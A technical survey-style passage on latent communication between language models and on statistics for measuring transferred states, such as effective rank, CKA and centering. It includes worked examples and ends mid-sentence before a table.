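# Measuring transferred information in neural networks without decoding it: effective rank, representational similarity and attention statistics

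## What models transfer, and what can be measured without decoding it

In latent communication, one language model passes its internal numerical states to another instead of writing a message in text. Most systems that combine several language models still use text. For example, a planner writes a plan, a critic replies, and another model writes the code, and people can inspect the exchange afterwards. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen latent systems, describes three drawbacks of using text. The sending model has to generate its message piece by piece, the receiving model has to process all of it again, and a message of limited length may omit alternatives and uncertainty present in the sender's computation.

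Passing internal states directly avoids some of this work, but it also removes the readable record, because the receiver gets a large block of numbers. Researchers therefore measure how many independent directions the numbers vary along, how closely two blocks match, and how much of the receiver's attention falls on the blocks. These statistics can be computed without translating the numbers into words, but it is harder to determine how much they reveal about the information transferred.

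### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers, so a 200-token passage produces about 8.6 million numbers in hidden states alone.

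In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the hidden state after a layer as the sum of the previous hidden state and the outputs of an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (a small network that processes each token's vector separately). A hidden state late in the stack is thus the original embedding plus everything the layers have added to it. The same vector can hold information about the word, its context and the model's prediction.

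Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention module contains several heads, and each head multiplies a token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. It divides these inner products by the square root of the head's dimension and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix to produce its output. Because the weights sum to 1, more weight on one token leaves less for the rest.

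The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change during generation, so the model stores them in the KV cache. In the prefill phase, the model fills the cache by processing the whole prompt in parallel. In the decode phase, it adds one entry per layer for each token it generates. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports a cache size of 144 KiB per token position for Qwen 3 8B. A 1,000-token passage, which is a few kilobytes as text, therefore takes up about 147 megabytes as a cache.

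Researchers arrange the states as a matrix to compute statistics. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, or feature. In work on latent messages, the rows are often the tokens of a single message. The order of the columns usually has no meaning, and two models could hold the same arrangement of points in coordinates that differ by a rotation. Many measures are therefore invariant to these changes, which means their values stay the same when someone reorders the columns or rotates the representation.

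### Messages that never become text

According to Liu, latent systems became practical around 2023 and 2024, largely because developers released capable models with open weights. A system that injects one model's states into another needs access to the internals of both. Liu sorts the systems by carrier, the kind of state they transmit. The main carriers are embeddings, hidden states and KV caches.

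*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CIPHER, a method in which language models send each other embeddings. A language model ordinarily computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. CIPHER instead transmits the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, the receiver gets a blend of the two embeddings in those proportions. A person can roughly read such a message by finding the token whose embedding is nearest to each vector, but this discards the blend that the method was meant to preserve.

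*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that transmits hidden states from a sender to a receiver. The sender generates a plan, and the system collects the last-layer hidden state that precedes each token of the plan. A small trained adapter rescales these vectors, and the receiver takes them as input between two marker tokens, in place of the plan's text. In this basic version, the plan still exists as readable text. Du and colleagues also trained a version in which the sender produces a much shorter sequence of vectors, as few as eight, without generating any text.

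In LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), models pass on their KV caches instead of text. Each model first performs a number of latent steps, up to 80 in the paper's experiments. In an ordinary step, the model converts its last hidden state into token probabilities, picks a token, and uses that token's embedding as its next input. In a latent step, it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which brings it closer to the range of normal embeddings, and uses the result as its next input. After these steps, the system copies the KV cache from every layer, covering both the prompt and the latent steps, and places it in front of the next model's own cache. Only the last model in the chain writes text. Zou and colleagues report answers about four times faster than with text exchange, and 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens.

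Joining two caches requires adjusting token positions even when both models are identical. Each key is rotated according to its token's position, so *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) renumbers the sender's positions to follow the receiver's prompt. Its experiments use only copies of the same model, since the receiver can treat another model's cache as its own only if both share the same parameters. For models that differ, *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to project one model's cache into the other's space and fuse the two caches.

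A latent step produces no text to read. Rossi and colleagues point out that its position in the sequence has no token ID and exists only as a continuous vector. Multiplying the hidden state by the model's output matrix gives a list of the most probable tokens, but this list is an interpretation of the step, because the model never selected any of those tokens and its next step depends on the whole vector.

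The size of these messages does not show how rich they are. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token can convey with more than 40,000 bits for one hidden state, but the second figure is raw storage capacity. A vector of random numbers of the same length and precision would have the same capacity.

### Content and decoding

Content here means information in a representation about a specified variable. In an experiment from *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026), that variable is the answer to a question about a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The sender got the full passage, while the receiver got the question and the same passage with the answer blanked out. The receiver answered 18% of the questions without help and 66.5% with the full passage, so a useful transfer should raise its score above 18%.

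Decoding means recovering text or a named variable from a representation. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, stresses that the method inherently requires the researcher to define the property in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes find only the concepts that someone was already looking for. This seriously limits their use on latent messages. A probe for whether the sender's answer is correct would not reveal that the message also contained, for example, a password from the sender's prompt.

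Probing results can also be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may succeed by picking up something that correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. One remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A low score is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too weak to extract information that is present. Even a sound positive result shows only that the information is present, since it may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on what the model does next. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply this distinction between presence and use to messages between models, and replace the message to test whether its content affects the receiver.

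Newer decoders don't need a preset question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes a hidden state in free text and a second model tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four released autoencoders of this kind. Another model that saw only the description could classify properties of the source text, such as topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. But the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the individual claims in the descriptions. One autoencoder of the same design, given a sentence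 about a singer's real name, produced several different wrong names. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the source text, so a true statement about the model's own inferences could count as unsupported, but the descriptions still can't be treated as reliable translations of a latent message.

Decoding is still a reasonable choice where the variable is known and labels exist, because a careful probe tests for the content directly, which a general statistic cannot do. General statistics are useful because they take little compute, need no labels, and apply in the same way to any layer or carrier.

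### What the statistics describe

Most of these statistics describe geometry, meaning the lengths, angles and distances among the rows of a representation. Effective rank is a way of counting the directions along which the rows vary. A hidden state may have thousands of entries, while the states for a given set of inputs vary along only a few dozen directions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two representations from 0 to 1, for instance the sender's and receiver's states for the same inputs. Adding up the attention weights on the sender's positions shows how much the receiver attends to them. These weights depend on the receiver's queries as well as the message, so they don't describe the message alone.

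The geometry of a representation can change without its content changing, and vice versa. Multiplying one column by 100 loses no information, since dividing by 100 restores the original, but it may drastically change the distances and angles among the rows. The reverse happened when Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with close substitutes, each the nearest match from a bank of 6,000 genuine keys that the same model had produced on other texts. Accuracy fell to zero, even though the substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the true keys (1 would mean the same direction) and produced attention scores that correlated at 0.892 with the true scores.

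They explain that softmax weights depend on which keys score highest, and a small displacement can change the order. The receiver's score of zero is also well below the 18% it reached with the answer blanked out, so the swap seems to have disrupted its attention altogether, not just withheld one fact. The substitutes may still have contained some trace of the answer, but the experiment shows that high similarity does not guarantee a usable message.

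### Singular values

Measures of dimensionality start from the singular values of a matrix. If a matrix has two columns, each row can be plotted as a point in a plane. The first singular value comes from the line through the origin that maximizes the sum of the squared lengths of the points' projections onto it. The square root of that sum is the first singular value, and the same calculation along the perpendicular line gives the second. With more columns, each new line maximizes the same sum while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

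If the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) of a matrix are treated as points, the best-fitting line through the origin runs at 45 degrees. Each point projects onto it at a distance of 3/√2 from the origin. The squared distances are each 4.5 and sum to 9, so the first singular value is √9 = 3. Along the perpendicular line, the squared distances are each 0.5 and sum to 1, so the second singular value is 1.

| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Shares of the squared total |
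|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (1, 1) | 3.16 and 0 | 100% and 0% |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 90% and 10% |
| (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | 2.24 and 2.24 | 50% and 50% |

The squared entries of each matrix add up to 10, and so do its squared singular values. The matrices differ in how that total divides between the two directions. Ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is 1 for the first matrix and 2 for the other two, even though the middle one lies mostly along a single line. Effective rank gives the middle matrix a value between 1 and 2.

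The spectrum of the representation is the list of its singular values, or of their squares. Swapping the two rows of any matrix in the table leaves its spectrum unchanged. If the first row were the hidden state for "Paris" and the second were the hidden state for "Rome", the swap would give each city the other's state, but no statistic that depends only on the spectrum would change. CKA, however, depends on which row belongs to which input.

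### Origins of the measures

These tools were developed before latent communication, for other problems. Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli proposed effective rank in 2007 for signal processing. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in neuroscience, because a neuron in one brain has no obvious counterpart in a computer model or another brain. They recorded each system's responses to the same set of stimuli, tabulated how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differed, and compared the tables. The same method works for two neural networks whose hidden states have different lengths.

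During the 2010s, researchers compared neural networks using correlations between individual neurons, canonical correlation analysis and other methods, before Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in 2019. Barez and colleagues describe the main concern of this work as convergent learning, the question of whether networks that start from different random values and train independently end up with similar representations. The two networks being compared process the same inputs but exchange no messages. Fu and colleagues later applied effective rank to caches that one model transfers to another. They interpreted an increase after fusion as a sign of richer semantics, drawing a conclusion about content from a measure of geometry.

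## Choosing and preparing the matrix

A latent message can yield many matrices. A KV cache, for instance, contains keys and values for every token, head and layer, and a researcher has to select some of these and arrange them in rows and columns before computing any statistic. These choices can change the result several-fold.

Many studies report matrix entropy, which is the entropy of the squared singular values after each is divided by their sum. It is zero when a single direction accounts for the whole sum, and it rises as the values become more even. Its exponential is one version of effective rank.

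### Tokens, latent steps or whole examples

A row can stand for one token or for a whole text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compute matrix entropy both ways. For "prompt entropy", the rows are the token vectors of a single prompt, and the result describes how widely they spread out. For "dataset entropy", each row is the average of one prompt's token vectors, and the result describes how far apart the model places different texts. A sender's messages could score high on prompt entropy and low on dataset entropy if the tokens varied within each message but their averages barely differed from one message to the next.

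When the message comes from latent steps, each step can be a row. In *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three agents (copies of a model with different roles) performed 40 latent steps each. A matrix with 40 rows has at most 40 independent directions, however long the hidden states are. The effective rank was 7 to 11 for each agent alone and 15 to 16 for all three agents' steps stacked together, so comparisons should use equal numbers of rows. Similarity scores also depend on the number of rows and need a separate correction.

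The available rows depend on when the researcher records them. Liu notes that a model has hidden states for every input token during prefill, but only for the newest token during decoding. The message may also change before it reaches the receiver. For Interlat, Du and colleagues trained an adapter that includes a self-attention layer. This layer mixes information between rows, so the matrices before and after the adapter can have different spectra.

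Some studies average many tokens into each row. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers of a large model that would best help a small model guess its next tokens. They kept the 30% of tokens after which the large model was least certain what came next, which cut the variance of entropy between prompts by 36% to 48%. They split these tokens into blocks of 32, then averaged across blocks and 200 text samples, leaving 32 rows per layer. Averaging unrelated tokens cancels much of what is specific to each one, so the low entropies they report, between 0.04 and 0.91, probably understate how much individual tokens vary.

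### Layers and heads

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Goel and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.469 at layer 28 and 0.044 at layer 35, the last layer. When they joined layers 2, 18 and 33 side by side, so that each row held the states of all three, the entropy was 0.441, lower than at layer 28 alone. The Gram matrix of the joined layers is the sum of their separate Gram matrices, so layers with longer vectors count for more. Rescaling every layer to the same total squared length before joining would weight them equally.

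A cache offers more options, because it has separate axes for tokens, features, heads and layers. Krishnan and Schulz (2026), in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, flattened the same cache along each axis in turn. They counted how many directions were needed to reconstruct it with a relative error of at most 10%, which means keeping 99% of the squared total. For layer 15 of Mistral-7B and a text of 1,024 tokens, the counts were:

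| Rows of the matrix | Directions for keys | Directions for values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 225 | 576 |
| 128 features | 100 | 126 |
| 8 heads | 8 | 8 |

Measuring heads separately and adding up the counts can overstate the dimensionality of the whole cache. Mu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SALS*, a method for compressing caches, prove that a set of directions fitted to all heads together captures at least as much variance as the same number of directions divided equally among the heads. This is because any set of per-head directions is also available to the joint fit.

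Whether neighboring layers look redundant depends on the measure. *xKV* (2025) compared the caches of different layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found modest cosine similarity between the vectors for the same token, but high CKA for many pairs of layers. *VFold* (2026) found the same pattern for both keys and values. The results differ because cosine similarity compares two layers coordinate by coordinate, while CKA compares the relations among tokens, which do not change when the coordinates are rotated. *VFold* also reports that averaging adjacent layers works far better for values than for keys, so high CKA does not make layers interchangeable.

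### Keys or values

The table above shows a large gap between keys and values, which Krishnan and Schulz found throughout Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. At equal compression, the median error for values was about 2.4 times the error for keys. They suggest that keys compress with less error because they only have to produce the right scores when multiplied with queries, and a few directions may be enough. Values supply the vectors that attention adds up, so they have to preserve content under many weightings. The learned matrices in Mistral-7B fit this account, since the largest singular value of the key matrix is about 36 times the smallest, compared with about 6 times for the value matrix.

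Results for values vary, though. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) cites some studies in which values compressed badly and others in which partial compression did little harm, and concludes that the effective rank of values depends on the model and the method. In any case, a low rank for keys is weak evidence about how much content a message carries, because values supply most of what the receiver takes in.

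### Before or after positional rotation

Most current models use rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers in each key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. It does not change the values.

Rotating keys by position can raise their effective rank without adding content. Suppose four tokens all have the key (1, 0), so the keys lie along one direction and their effective rank is 1. If each position adds a quarter turn, the keys become (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These use two directions equally, so the effective rank is 2. *KV-COBRA* (2026) gives the same explanation for real caches: any fixed set of directions has to fit an average over many differently rotated copies of the keys, and this average is spread more evenly.

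In Mistral-7B, Krishnan and Schulz found that the top eight directions of the token matrix accounted for 82.5% of the sum of squares before rotation and 65.3% after it. Mu and colleagues also needed more directions to capture 90% of the variance after rotation, in both Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. The effect may be small over short stretches of tokens. *PuzzleKV* (2026) compressed keys in pages of 32 tokens. Its average accuracy on a long-context test was 90.88% with unrotated keys and 90.40% with rotated ones.

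By contrast, one older paper, *Effectively Compress KV Heads for LLM* (2024), reports that rotation generally lowers the rank of the key cache in LLaMA2-7B. That experiment pooled 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens and used shares of the singular values rather than of their squares, which gives minor directions more weight. Either choice might explain the disagreement.

Unrotated keys are better for comparing messages at different positions, because rotation would make position count as a difference between them. The receiver, however, matches its queries against keys rotated to the positions it assigns.

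### Matching the rows

Unlike effective rank, similarity measures such as CKA require row *i* of both matrices to come from the same input. If two models process the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rows match automatically.

When two models use different tokenizers, one extra token can shift every later row. For example, suppose two models have states with one column, and both assign the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 to the words of a four-word text. The second model's tokenizer splits the first word into two tokens, each with the value 1, so its rows are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. Comparing the first four rows of each model gives a CKA of 0.33, although the models' values match for every word. Comparing the states at the end of each word gives a CKA of 1.

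*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of matching to train a network that converts one model's cache for use by another. It compares only positions where a token ends at the same character in both tokenizations, so both models have read the same text by that point. This excludes the other tokens, and a study should state how many remain.

Layers and heads need matching too. Chen and colleagues pair layers by relative depth, so layer 18 of a 36-layer receiver goes with layer 14 of a 28-layer sender. They pair heads by index, which is arbitrary for separately trained models. Their network can learn to compensate for a poor pairing, but nothing corrects for it in a similarity score computed head by head.

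Matching latent steps by number alone is riskier. In LatCom, Zhang and colleagues compute CKA between the step sequences of agents acting as math, science and code specialists. Step 10 of the math agent and step 10 of the code agent belong to the same problem, but they don't correspond the way two states for the same word do. CKA can then reflect shared timing. If each agent's states shift by a constant vector at each step, CKA is 1 even when the two agents' vectors are unrelated. Comparing agents that worked on different problems would show how much of a score comes from timing.

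### Centering

Centering a matrix means subtracting from each column its own average, so that every column averages zero. It matters because the hidden states of a model often share a large common component. In the following example, two models process four inputs. Their vectors share a large mean and nothing else:

| Input | First model | Second model | Raw cosine | Centered cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
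| A | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0 |
| D | (10, −1, 0) | (10, 0, −1) | 0.99 | 0 |

The first model separates inputs A and B from C and D, while the second separates A and C from B and D. The raw cosine similarity comes almost entirely from the 10 in the first column. After centering, input A becomes (0, 1, 0) in one model and (0, 0, 1) in the other, so their cosine similarity is 0. The CKA formula likewise gives 0 with centering and 0.9999 without it.

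Real messages show similar drops. In LatCom, centering cut the average cosine between agents from more than 0.55 to less than 0.08. LatCom's CKA formula has no centering step, so its CKA scores include the shared mean unless Zhang and colleagues centered the matrices beforehand. It is common to center for CKA but not for matrix entropy, as Goel and colleagues do. Without centering, the first singular value may mostly reflect the mean.

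The result also depends on which mean is subtracted. Subtracting the mean of a single message's rows removes anything those rows share, which could include content, such as a topic that affects every token. Subtracting a mean taken over many unrelated messages removes what the model adds to all of them and keeps what is particular to this one.

### Outlier features and massive activations

Outlier features are columns whose values are much larger than the rest across most tokens. *KVQuant* (2024) describes such columns in keys before rotation. If the large value is nearly constant, centering removes most of it.

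Massive activations are extremely large entries in the hidden states of a few tokens, most often the start-of-sequence token. They make one row of the matrix far longer than the others. Centering doesn't fix this, because in a message of 200 tokens, subtracting the average row leaves the long row with about 99.5% of its length.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on how much one such row dominates the spectrum. Let *M* be the squared length of the first row, *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the fraction of *R* that lies along the direction of the first row. The squared projections of all rows onto that direction sum to *M* + α*R*. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of such sums over all directions, so it is at least *M* + α*R*, and its share of the total is at least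 (*M* + α*R*)/(*M* + *R*). When *M* is much larger than *R*, this share is close to 1 regardless of the directions of the other rows.

To see the size of the effect, take 200 tokens that all point in perpendicular directions, and lengthen only the first:

| Length of the first token, relative to the others | Effective rank of the sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 10 | 64 |
| 100 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 |

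The other 199 tokens are identical in every row of the table, so a single token can drive the measured dimensionality of a whole sequence towards 1.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this pattern in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 math problems. In the middle layers, the length of the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and matrix entropy fell below 0.5 bits. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. At the same depth, the first token became an attention sink, as the share of heads giving it at least 30% of their attention rose to nearly 1.

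They then tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's multilayer perceptron adds to the first token. That token stayed within twice the length of the others, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits where it normally drops to 0.02, and the attention sink disappeared. The paper gives these entropies in bits but also describes them as normalized, so their scale is unclear. Since the prompts had at most 1,024 tokens, 0.02 means an effective rank between about 1.01 and 1.15 on either reading.

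This finding changes how to interpret the "compression valley", the fall in entropy that Skean and colleagues observed in the middle layers of language models. One uninformative token can cause much of this fall. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's hidden states were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, where entropy is lowest, so the other tokens keep their content there. In the last layers, the tokens' hidden states return to similar lengths and entropy rises again, so comparing a middle layer with a final one partly measures the length of the first token's hidden state.

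Computing the spectrum with and without the first token is a simple check. Some models have several massive tokens, so listing the row lengths to look for others is safer. Whether the problem arises also depends on the message, because a full set of hidden states for a prompt includes the first token, while a message made only of latent steps does not. The value vectors of an attention sink are close to zero, so a row that is long in the hidden states may not be long in the value cache. Rescaling every row to length 1 is another remedy, but it discards real differences in length.

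### What a report should state

Another researcher can reproduce a measurement only if the report specifies:

- the model, the layer, and the point in the computation where the states were recorded, such as before or after an adapter;
- for a cache, the heads, whether the matrix holds keys or values, and whether the keys are rotated;
- what a row is, the numbers of rows and columns, and any filtering or averaging of tokens;
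- whether layers, heads or agents are joined, whether as extra rows or extra columns, and with what rescaling;
- for similarity measures, the rule for matching rows, layers and heads, and the share of rows left after matching;
- whether the matrix is centered, and on which average;
- the result with and without the first token and any other unusually long rows;
- whether the spectrum uses singular values or their squares, and the base and normalization of any entropy;
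- whether the result is an average over separate messages or comes from one pooled matrix.

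## Measuring dimensionality: effective rank and related quantities

After choosing a matrix, a researcher has to reduce its singular values to a single count of directions. Several formulas do this, and they can give widely different results. For singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the results range from 1.3 to 4.

### From algebraic rank to effective rank

The ordinary (algebraic) rank is 4 in this example because all four values are above zero. It describes real hidden states poorly, because noise and rounding errors leave almost every singular value at least slightly above zero. Counting only the values above a threshold helps, but the result depends on the threshold.

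In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli avoided the threshold by treating each singular value as a share of their total. In the example, the values sum to 18, so the shares are 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056. The Shannon entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 1.087, and its exponential, 2.97, is the effective rank. The exponential turns the entropy into a count, because *k* equal singular values have an entropy of ln *k* and so an effective rank of *k*. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the algebraic rank.

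Many later papers do the same calculation with the squared singular values, which here are 100, 25, 4 and 1. They sum to 130 and give an effective rank of 1.94. Squaring makes the large values more dominant, so this version never exceeds the original one. It also fits hidden states better, because Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions of random vectors whose variances equal the singular values. In a centered representation, the variances are proportional to the squared singular values.

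Two other measures use the squared singular values without computing an entropy. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The stable rank is their sum divided by the largest of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of values above zero | 4 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | exponential of the entropy of 10, 5, 2, 1 | 2.97 |
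| Effective rank from squared values | exponential of the entropy of 100, 25, 4, 1 | 1.94 |
| Participation ratio | 130² / (100² + 25² + 4² + 1²) | 1.59 |
| Stable rank | 130 / 100 | 1.30 |

The stable rank and the participation ratio also take less computation. As the tutorial *Matrix Effective Rank* points out, the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so the stable rank requires computing only the largest singular value. The participation ratio requires no singular values, because its denominator is the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix.

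### One family of formulas

The last three measures in the table are closely related. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, derives all of them from the shares of the squared values, which are 0.769, 0.192, 0.031 and 0.008 in the example. The derivation uses the Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon entropy with an adjustable order *q*:

H(*q*) = ln(Σ *p*^*q*) / (1 − *q*)

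A higher order gives more weight to the large shares. The exponential of H(*q*) gives each measure in turn:

- At *q* = 1 the formula becomes 0/0, but its limit is the Shannon entropy, so the exponential is the squared-value effective rank, 1.94.
- At *q* = 2 the exponential is 1/Σ *p*². The squared shares sum to 0.630, and 1/0.630 is the participation ratio, 1.59.
- As *q* grows without limit, only the largest share still counts. The exponential approaches 1/0.769, which is the stable rank, 1.30.

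Order 0 gives the algebraic rank, because every nonzero share raised to the power 0 equals 1. Rényi entropy never increases with *q*, so these four measures have the same descending order for any matrix, with ties only when all the nonzero shares are equal. Roy and Vetterli's original measure is not part of this sequence, because it uses shares of the unsquared values.

Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate, but advises against the stable rank because it is too insensitive. A matrix with squared singular values of 100, 10, 10 and 10 would also have a stable rank of 1.30, although its smaller directions are much more even.

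Small directions can matter a great deal to a model's accuracy. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, removed directions from models' hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options. When they kept only the ten largest directions, the accuracy of Pythia-1B fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about chance level, and that of OLMo-2-7B fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. Removing only those ten directions changed accuracy by about one point or less in both models. The directions that largely determine the participation ratio and the stable rank were therefore barely needed for this task.

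### The same name for different formulas

Papers use "effective rank" for several of these measures. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) defines it as the participation ratio, which would be 1.59 for the example. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) cites Roy and Vetterli's definition but applies it to the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix. These are the squared singular values of the underlying representation, so the result would be 1.94 instead of 2.97.

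The gap can be much larger when one row dominates. In the earlier example of 200 perpendicular tokens with the first lengthened a hundredfold, the effective rank is 1.22 with squared singular values and 64 with unsquared ones. The effects that papers report can be small by comparison. Fu and colleagues found that the average effective rank of a receiver's keys was 388 before fusion and 395 after.

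A value from one formula cannot be converted to a value from another, because two matrices can have the same value under the first formula and different values under the second. Results from two papers are comparable only if both report using the same formula. If papers published the singular values, readers could compute any of the measures.

### Directions and distances

Multiplying a matrix by a constant or rotating it leaves all five measures unchanged. They therefore count the directions along which the rows differ, regardless of how far apart the rows are. Nearly identical vectors can have a high effective rank after centering if their small differences point in many directions.

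In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to write metaphors about twelve topics, with 50 answers per model and topic, and converted each answer to a vector with an embedding model. For the topic "time", 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and answers from the same model were closer together than for any other topic. Yet "time" was among the two most diverse topics by either effective rank or participation ratio, because the small differences among its answers were spread over many directions. Reporting the total variance or the average distance between vectors alongside the rank would reveal when a high rank reflects only small differences.

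### Limits from the number of rows

None of these measures can exceed the number of rows, *n*, and centering lowers this limit to *n* − 1, because the centered rows sum to zero.

Having few rows also lowers the result well before it reaches this limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain why this happens to the participation ratio. The effect is easiest to see with uncentered rows of length 1, where the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared inner product over all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. Each self-pair contributes 1, the largest possible value. Self-pairs make up 1/*n* of all pairs, so they raise the average, and lower the participation ratio, most when *n* is small.

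Suppose the squared inner product of two different rows averages 0.02, which corresponds to a true dimensionality of 50. With 40 rows, pairing each row with itself raises the overall average to 0.0445, and the measured participation ratio is about 22. With 400 rows from the same source, it is about 45. A researcher comparing a short message with a long one could mistake this effect of length for a difference in richness.

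Chun and colleagues give a more general approximation for large matrices whose rows all have similar lengths, and whose columns do too:

1/measured ≈ 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true

The term for columns matters in neuroscience, where an experiment records only some of the neurons. For a language model, a researcher can record every column, so the number of rows is the main concern.

Their correction leaves out the self-pairs and averages only over pairs of different rows. In the example, this gives 0.02, which recovers the true value of 50 from 40 rows. Centering complicates the formula because the mean comes from the same few rows. The full version averages products of entries from up to four different rows, so it needs at least four rows. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

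In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of matrix sizes. Chun and colleagues also tested it on Llama 3, using the last token's hidden state for each of 483 sentences in nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low, although it rose and fell across layers in roughly the same pattern.

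The correction assumes that the rows are independent draws from a larger population. This is reasonable for one vector per prompt, but each token or latent step in a message depends on the ones before it. The correction also applies only to the participation ratio. For the entropy-based version, Del Giudice suggests shrinkage methods, which reduce the large eigenvalues and raise the small ones before the calculation. A simpler option is to draw the same number of rows from each message before comparing them.

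If a receiver gets 40 vectors, the uncorrected value accurately describes those 40 vectors. The correction is for questions about the sender, such as how many directions its states would occupy if it produced many more of them.

### Combining groups

Researchers often have several groups of rows, such as the messages of different agents. The effective rank of the pooled rows depends on how the groups' directions overlap, so it need not equal the sum of the groups' effective ranks.

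Suppose two centered messages both have the singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, so that each has a squared-value effective rank of 1.94. Stacking their rows in one matrix can give very different results:

| Relation between the two messages | Pooled effective rank |
|---|---|
| Same directions, with the same sizes | 1.94 |
| Same directions, with the sizes in reverse order | 3.40 |
| Entirely perpendicular directions | 3.88 |
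| Same directions and sizes, but with means far apart | 1.14 |

In the first three rows of the table, the two messages have the same mean, so their squared values in each direction add up, and the pooled effective rank depends on how even the sums are. In the second row, the large values of one message are in the same directions as the small values of the other, which evens out the spectrum. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, which include covariance matrices, is never more than the sum of their effective ranks. The pooled effective rank of two messages with the same mean therefore cannot exceed 3.88, and it reaches this limit only when their directions are perpendicular.

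The last row of the table adds a squared singular value of 10,000 along the line between the two means. This direction dominates the pooled spectrum, so the pooled value is lower than the value for either message. A between-group measurement, which uses only the two means, gives exactly 1.

The metaphor experiment shows the same divergence in real data. Schaeffer and colleagues measured effective rank within each model's answers, between the models' average answers, and for all answers pooled. They then repeated the measurement after telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The values are averages over the twelve topics:

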